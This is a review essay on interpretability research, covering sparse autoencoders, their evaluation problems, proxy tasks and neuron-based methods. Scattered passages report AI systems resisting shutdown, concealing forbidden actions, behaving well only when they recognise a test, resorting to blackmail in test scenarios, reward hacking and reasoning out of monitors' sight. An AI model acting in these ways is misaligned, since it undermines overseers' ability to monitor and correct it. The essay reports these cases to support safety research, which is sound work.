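The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active directions. The scores improved, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues admit that they couldn't say what a lower error would allow anyone to do, and that after six months they had learned little about whether the method would succeed.

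A research team expected a classifier built from a few readable features of a sparse autoencoder to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, which reads the model's raw activations. In a study published in March 2025, the team trained both kinds to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The ordinary probe remained close to perfect, while the sparse autoencoder classifier did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the new ones. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model with sparse autoencoders also went badly, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

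Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares methods on two of Google's Gemma models. It tests how well each method detects whether a text contains a given concept, and how well it steers the model, which means pushing its answers towards that concept. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. Simple methods that learn from labelled examples were best at detection. One of them subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that changed the model's activations.

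The steering result has weakened since then. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that directions that respond to a concept in the input often have little effect on the output. Choosing directions by their effect on the output made steering with sparse autoencoders two to three times more effective, and about as effective as methods trained on labelled examples.

The detection result has held up better. Nanda, Engels and colleagues mention one exception, a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed better for spotting personal information, but even there the autoencoders did worse than the alternative on English-only data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found a similar gap for single neurons, which usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The company Goodfire used probes to catch reward hacking,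 where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

In most of these comparisons, somebody had already decided what to look for. A probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples of them, so it can't find a problem that nobody has thought of. Nanda, Engels and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding such problems. Researchers they supervised were studying why language models make things up, and found directions they hadn't been looking for, which were active on the names of people and things the model knew facts about. Steering the model along these directions could make it invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

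So the team's answer to the question of vocabulary depends on whether researchers know what they are looking for. Those who do should start from a human concept and collect examples of it, while those who don't should look through the features that a tool finds in the model. Here too, sparse autoencoders now have an alternative, natural language autoencoders, which did better in the automated audits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran.

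### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team kept the larger ambition for longer. Its main aim was to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

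One reason is that people can now rely less on reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not show.

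These reasons count against part of DeepMind's advice. In 2025 the DeepMind team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from written reasoning alone, and the shutdown study depended on that reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, reading what they write, the easiest method, will often miss what matters, and a pragmatist will have to look inside the model.

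Anthropic still relies on internal states, but much less on a full account of the mechanism. Lindsey says such an account has proved hard to get, while turning activations into text has gone better. The company now uses tools of that kind in monitors it runs on models in use, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Work on other ways of reading activations continues. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool", and in the October one, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, a readout like this is at most one step of a mechanistic explanation.

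### Useful to whom?

DeepMind's proxy tasks measure whether researchers succeed at something. They don't show whether an explanation helps a loan applicant or a doctor, which is what people who hold the human-centred position care about. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, 2026) argues that an explanation has value only if the person who receives it can understand it and act on it. An accurate picture of a model's internal representations may still not help anyone make a decision.

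They hold that a useful explanation must also be consistent with the model, or at least with the particular behaviour it is about, and that a faithful explanation can still be too coarse to be useful. They want researchers to say first who an explanation is for and what that person will do with it, and to derive the other requirements from that. They exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding. This approach doesn't favour human concepts as such, since an engineer looking for a fault may be well served by a direction in the model identified only by a number.

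To find out how often researchers do this, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 22 of the 25 they checked by hand, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for such errors to matter much.

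They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Eight either hadn't checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped at least moderately. The shares are rough because the sample is small, but the answers show that people can feel helped by an explanation nobody has checked, which is why usefulness needs a proper test.

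DeepMind's researchers want to try things quickly and let results guide them, while Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions and standards before more methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning advanced by trial and error and the theory came later. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, accuracy, and that explainability has none. Proxy tasks are an attempt to provide one, but they can do so for people outside the laboratory only if the tasks include those people.

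### Success for the wrong reason

A tool can succeed at a task by relying on a correlation, then fail when conditions change. The fish classifier that relies on fishermen's fingers, for instance, would fail in an aquarium. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that picks up only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

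Their best case has the same weakness. Subtracting the "test" direction made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, which suggests that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests. But the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but says that researchers have to check for it. Lindsey's group also found that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. All of them worked if judged by what the model said about tests, so that measure alone couldn't show which, if any, had changed whether the model recognised the test.

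The auditing game has a loophole too. The auditors received a sample of the training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. The shutdown study's explanation may still be right for Gemini, but it doesn't hold for every model. Palisade, another organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown priority.

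The pragmatists reply that this is an argument for better tasks. Researchers should keep asking how a model or method could succeed on a proxy task without achieving the real goal, test on different data, and replace the task when it stops being informative. They can also test an explanation with a prediction that only a correct explanation is likely to get right, such as the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving. Complete reverse-engineering needs tests too, since a low reconstruction error doesn't show that anyone understands the model.

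The harmful-intent study strengthens their reply. If readable features gave a real understanding of the model, the classifier built from them should have performed better when the data changed, but it performed worse. Those features may simply have been the wrong ones, so the result doesn't show that understanding is useless.

Still, the reply covers only conditions that researchers can create today, and the models they worry about most don't exist yet. A correct account of the mechanism would have an advantage under other conditions because, as with the OR/AND model, it can predict the effects of untried changes. That advantage remains theoretical for large models because nobody has such an account of one.

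One critic, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, fears that researchers will miss major discoveries if they only take on projects with a foreseeable benefit, arguing that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that the most important discoveries may come from undirected curiosity and thinks some of the field should follow it, though its members disagree about how much. The team recommends a time limit on such work, ideally two weeks, after which the researcher must look for a task that the new idea helps with. A researcher who finds none may extend the limit once.

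## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features?

Pragmatists can use a sparse autoencoder without caring whether its directions are the model's own features. Anyone who wants explanations in the model's own variables, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, has to find those variables first. Sparse autoencoders have been the main tool for this in networks too large to analyze by hand. If the network doesn't compute with the directions an autoencoder finds, there is no special reason to think an explanation built from them is faithful, and it is harder to read than one in human concepts.

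### How the training works

The encoder in a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, one for each direction in the dictionary. Most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to get x̂, a copy of x.

```
z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)
```

The columns of W_dec are the directions, each of length 1. W_enc holds the encoder's weights, the two b's are constant offsets, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity in z, and λ sets how much it counts. Some designs instead limit the activity directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero.

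The loss does not directly measure whether a dictionary contains the network's true features. The hope that training will find them rests on superposition. If every activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large number, the true directions can describe it in a few terms, while most other dictionaries need more. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active, with strength 5. The activation is then (3, 4). A dictionary with all three directions can rebuild it exactly from one term of size 5. A dictionary with only the first two also rebuilds it exactly, but needs terms of size 3 and 4. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours the dictionary that includes the third direction.

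By the same arithmetic, the loss can also fall when the autoencoder adds a feature that the network does not have. Suppose the network has only the first two features, "blue" and "square", and (3, 4) is its activation for a blue square. Adding a "blue square" direction, (0.6, 0.8), still lowers the loss from 0.7 to 0.5.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how often the method works by making artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. They measured the cosine similarity between each true feature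 and the nearest learned direction, with 0.8 as the threshold for a close match.

When the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In the more realistic setting, a few features were common and most were rare, with frequencies from about 6 in 100 down to 3 in a million. TopK recovered 43% of these features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

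All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the realistic setting, so the reconstruction score did not reflect that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. One reason is that the most common 8% of the features account for a little over half of all the activity, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without finding the rest.

The features in this test were active independently of each other, unlike real concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test with correlated and hierarchical features, and again found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good directions. They describe the test as a lower bound, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this test. With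 100 active directions, TopK's average similarity to the true features was 0.83. The other designs reached only 0.38 to 0.50, though they explained 84% to 89% of the variance.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that was prevented from learning properly would score badly. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions on activations from the model Gemma-2-2B and restricted some of them in three ways.

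- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when to use each one.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: random weights determine what activates each direction, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points.

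The probing score measures how well a single direction picks out texts with a given property, such as their language. The editing score comes from replacing part of the model's activation for one word with that for another. If the researchers transfer the right part from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK at one layer:

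| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single handicapped version kept up with the trained autoencoder on every measure. The paper's headline claim, that random baselines match trained autoencoders, relies on comparing the trained version with whichever handicapped version did best on each measure. Those best versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. For the interpretability score, one language model described each direction and another tested the description.

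The probing result is the most damaging to the metric. The frozen decoder's directions are random, yet it came within 0.03 of the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. The gap is also close to the noise in the test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder repeatedly on the same layer of the same model, and found that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. (Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise.)

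The editing result is weaker than it looks, because an edit with no effect should still score about 0.5. The score averages whether the intended fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. One frozen autoencoder for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained version. Relative to a baseline of 0.5, the frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is far below 0.72.

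The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained version on editing, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature training pulls it towards. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen version had plenty of room to learn. With a tighter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

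A direction can score well on interpretability without reflecting anything the model has learned to compute. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found directions about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. An untrained network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a direction can have a clear description because it reflects patterns in the text.

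Chanin found worse faults in two other scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. Both measure how switching off selected directions affects a probe. At some settings, both scores fell during training, which would wrongly suggest that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, he could reliably tell them apart with only 7 of 34 measures, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other measures was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual 5.

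These results don't prove that the trained directions are wrong. A trained autoencoder could contain many true features and still barely beat a random one if the test is too easy. The trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues call their results "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". Training the same autoencoder twice gives better evidence about the directions.

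### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If an autoencoder finds features that are really in the network, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired the directions across the two autoencoders to make the overall match as close as possible. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

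The two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 directions, shared only 30% of their directions. The two runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 directions each, shared 42%. After seven more autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. The older design with the penalty λ was more stable than TopK, although TopK did best in the artificial tests.

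Some of the unshared directions were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its nearest match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. So each run misses some directions that people can understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

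Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the same problem with 96 seeds on GPT-2 and found more encouraging results. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most directions reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable directions tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones tended to respond to phrases and broader meanings. The stable directions also mattered much more to the model's predictions. Removing a set of them did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that accounts for the unstable ones being active less often.

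The unstable directions differed individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Two people can describe positions on the same map using north and east or north-east and north-west, and neither pair of axes is the true one. If the unstable directions are like this, the region may be a property of the network, but the axes come from the autoencoder.

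### No right size

The researcher must also choose how many directions the dictionary has. In a small dictionary, one direction may cover all text in base64, a code for writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, that direction may split into separate directions for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting would be harmless if it ended at some size with a complete list of features that can't be divided. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a size and found reasons to doubt that one exists.

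"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. The test was to add directions from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. If a direction improved the reconstruction, it carried new information, and if it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had something similar. Of the 1,536 directions in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

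Large dictionaries had the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 directions, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It expressed each large-dictionary direction as a sum of about four of its own. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original direction out of five options 73% of the time. Many of the parts closely resembled directions from small dictionaries, so the large dictionary seemed to have combined simple features, as in the "blue square" example.

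However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained part may include something specific to Einstein, which the network could well use as a unit. So the experiment shows that people can decompose many directions, but it is weaker evidence that the network does.

### Absorption

A direction can also match its label on most inputs but unexpectedly fail on others. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a direction in a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to represent "starts with S". As a detector of such words, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it wasn't active on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter. A direction specific to "short" was active instead.

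The second direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first direction's. But the second direction was active about five times as strongly, so its component added a similar amount. To check that the model used this component, the researchers switched off the "short" direction, and the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. When they removed the S component beforehand, switching off the direction had no significant effect.

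They call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. "Short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder that puts both facts into one direction can rebuild the activation with one active direction instead of two. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder learned all four perfectly when they were active independently. But when one feature could be active only together with another, more general one, the direction for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

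Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is a serious problem for safety monitoring because a direction labelled "deception" might work on every example a researcher tries but stay inactive for one kind of deception that a more specific direction has absorbed.

### Evidence that some features are real

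Defenders of sparse autoencoders point out that changing the directions changes what the model does. Steering along directions for known names made models invent answers, and even the absorption study found a direction that controlled the model's spelling. Such experiments show that a direction affects the output, which a readable description alone can't show. But a direction can affect the output without being one of the network's own units. Pushing an activation along "blue square", for example, would change the output because it adds both "blue" and "square".

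Other defenders blame the instability on particular designs and settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries from different runs on a language model, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. This average over all pairs isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of pairs above a threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the directions that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

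*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the most ambitious defence. It assumes that activations are sums of a few "atomic" features, and proves that if these features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations, no other equally sparse dictionary can describe the activations exactly. This partly answers the "blue square" problem. The combined direction (0.6, 0.8) can replace "blue" and "square" only when they occur in the proportion 3 to 4. An activation of (4, 3) requires a second direction as well, so the replacement no longer reduces the number of active directions.

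They also prove that, under further conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. Many features should therefore persist as dictionaries grow, and dictionaries trained on two different sets of texts should share the features that are common in both sets. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers.

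- About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data varies most, never did better than 15%.
- Some general features that had split came back. In a dictionary of 512, one direction responded to 96% of the test words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap", so it seemed to mean "starts with a". At 2,048, the closest direction responded to only 24% and 34% of them, because more specific directions had taken over. In much larger dictionaries, a direction for "a" reappeared.

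The temporary loss of "starts with a" went away when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active directions at once as the largest. This suggests that too tight a limit on active directions causes much of the splitting. Chanin and colleagues, however, doubted that changing the size or the sparsity would be enough to fix absorption. The two findings come from different kinds of model. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in the inner layers of a model that writes text, and nobody has yet repeated Peng and colleagues' tests there.

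Persistence is good evidence that a direction isn't an accident of one training run. But patterns in the text could also make a direction persist, as Heap and colleagues' experiments with untrained networks show, so researchers still need interventions to find out whether the model uses it.

### Discovery without a unique dictionary

Another defence of sparse autoencoders is that they are useful even if they don't find the model's own features. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them, as the DeepMind team does, for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. For example, an auditor might use one to look for an unknown bias in a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might use one to look for an unknown predictor of disease.

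Researchers don't need a unique dictionary to look for biases, because they can use an autoencoder to find a suspected bias and then test it by other means. Instability can even help, since a second run may find something the first one missed. But it also means that failing to find a feature, such as a direction for deception, in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

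## Are neurons the model's own features?

Researchers can identify a network's neurons without training a second network. If neurons were the model's own features, researchers could study the network directly, without worrying about an autoencoder's seed or dictionary size. Most of the field gave up on this idea because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence.

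### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 blog post *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In another Anthropic study that year, a rater scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, OpenAI tried to describe neurons automatically and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

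*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists other reasons for the move away from neurons. Descriptions of a neuron changed with the dataset, and models seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next. Models also seemed to spread each fact over many neurons, which would make a single fact hard to find or edit.

Superposition was the usual explanation for polysemanticity, but as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, it is only one possible explanation. Suppose a network with two neurons stores just two features, along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't overlap and there is no superposition, but the first neuron is still active for both. Evidence against superposition is therefore not enough to show that neurons are the right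 units.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, though its title sounds more certain.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron. Researchers used to study such a neuron by having an algorithm draw the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training photos included many animals, so the drawings picked up whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the drawings closer to the way real photos activate the network, and also looked at what reduces the neuron's activity. They concluded that the neuron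 detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame or the nose of a car. Round things, such as balls and wheels, reduce its activity.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, which helps to recognise cars as well as dogs.

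If these readings are right, each neuron has a single function, which researchers had misidentified. Researchers also misidentified features in Othello-GPT, which they first described as "black or white" and later as "mine or yours".

The neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were still hard to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, because later improvements that help deep layers learn made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but their neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

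高 reports a harsher test in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and one of them replaced about ten separate curve detectors. Features from a sparse autoencoder responded to a range several times broader than the original neurons.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. The squeezed layer is an early one that detects curves and similar shapes, and most photos contain some of those. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that were nearly always present didn't share dimensions either, and the networks dropped the less important ones. Squeezing a late layer, which detects rarer things such as dog snouts, would be a better test. The comparison of networks of different sizes is closer to that test, because those networks were readable in every layer.

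### Poles and offshoots

In a transformer, the neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one piece of text at a time. In many current models each neuron multiplies two numbers:

```
a = SiLU(g · x) · (u · x)
the neuron adds a · w to the model's activation
```

x is the activation that enters the block, and g, u and w are lists of weights set during training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, then a is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, a is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts a multiple of w instead of adding one. If g · x is −5, the gate is almost shut and the neuron has very little effect for either value of u · x.

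A neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations can mean different things, so researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and describe each separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

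He explains the offshoots by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new triggers during training from the ones it already has. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained neuron would see two triggers that seem unrelated.

This account needs an independent check, because a chain of small steps can link almost anything. 高 retells an illustration in which a neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If that neuron counts as having one job with offshoots, it is hard to say which neuron wouldn't. Watching the neuron during training provides a check, because each new trigger should be close to an existing one. Cammarata reports that this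 has held everywhere he has looked, but an estimate based on neurons after training doesn't test it.

### Splitting a neuron into modes

A more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. Cammarata co-wrote it, and he and all his coauthors work at Goodfire, so the paper isn't an independent test of his essay.

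They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. They take this as a reason to concentrate on strong activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% for each neuron.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons had driven it on a given occasion and which later ones its output had affected. They then grouped occasions with similar connections into *modes*. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

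The advantage of grouping texts by connections instead of by subject is that nobody has to decide whether two texts are about the same thing. Two very different texts belong to one mode if the network uses the same parts to process them. Researchers must still choose how similar the connections have to be, and a looser standard gives fewer modes.

An AI agent then experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. It found that one neuron is active on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality. The team tested the descriptions in three ways.

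- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations piece by piece from the description alone. With these predictions in place of the real values, the network recovered 73% of the performance lost by switching the neuron off, as a share of the most it could have recovered.
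- A model wrote new text from the description, and the text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion pieces of text.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so the description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains. The simulation is more demanding because it also tests how strongly the neuron fires, and a wrong prediction damages the model's output.

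### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Earlier researchers had mostly asked what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, instead asked what a neuron contributes to the output. This is easier to determine because a neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed list of numbers, w.

They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to put w into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this method in July. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, and the average translates a direction inside the model into the words that direction makes the model more likely to use.

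One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards outputting "John". An automatically generated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include that name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, an output kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The older view was partly right about facts, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still understand how the model recalls it.

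The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron fires on unrelated inputs too, so whether it has one function depends on whether a researcher looks at what activates it or at its effect on the output. This matters in practice because an auditor who sees the neuron fire learns that the model is about to use the name, but not which John the text is about.

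The J-lens may also miss part of what a neuron adds. Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts it reads as a small privileged set on top of much more automatic processing. If a neuron adds "John" plus something that has no word, the lens may show only "John". The readings are also noisy, because some positions contribute bad gradients to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the readings mainly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results.

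In the second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings, with no labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but not better than trained classifiers. They were about as good as trained methods for steering. They also helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model by further training. Neurons have a practical advantage in this task because each neuron in the altered model has a counterpart in the original, so researchers can compare the two directly.

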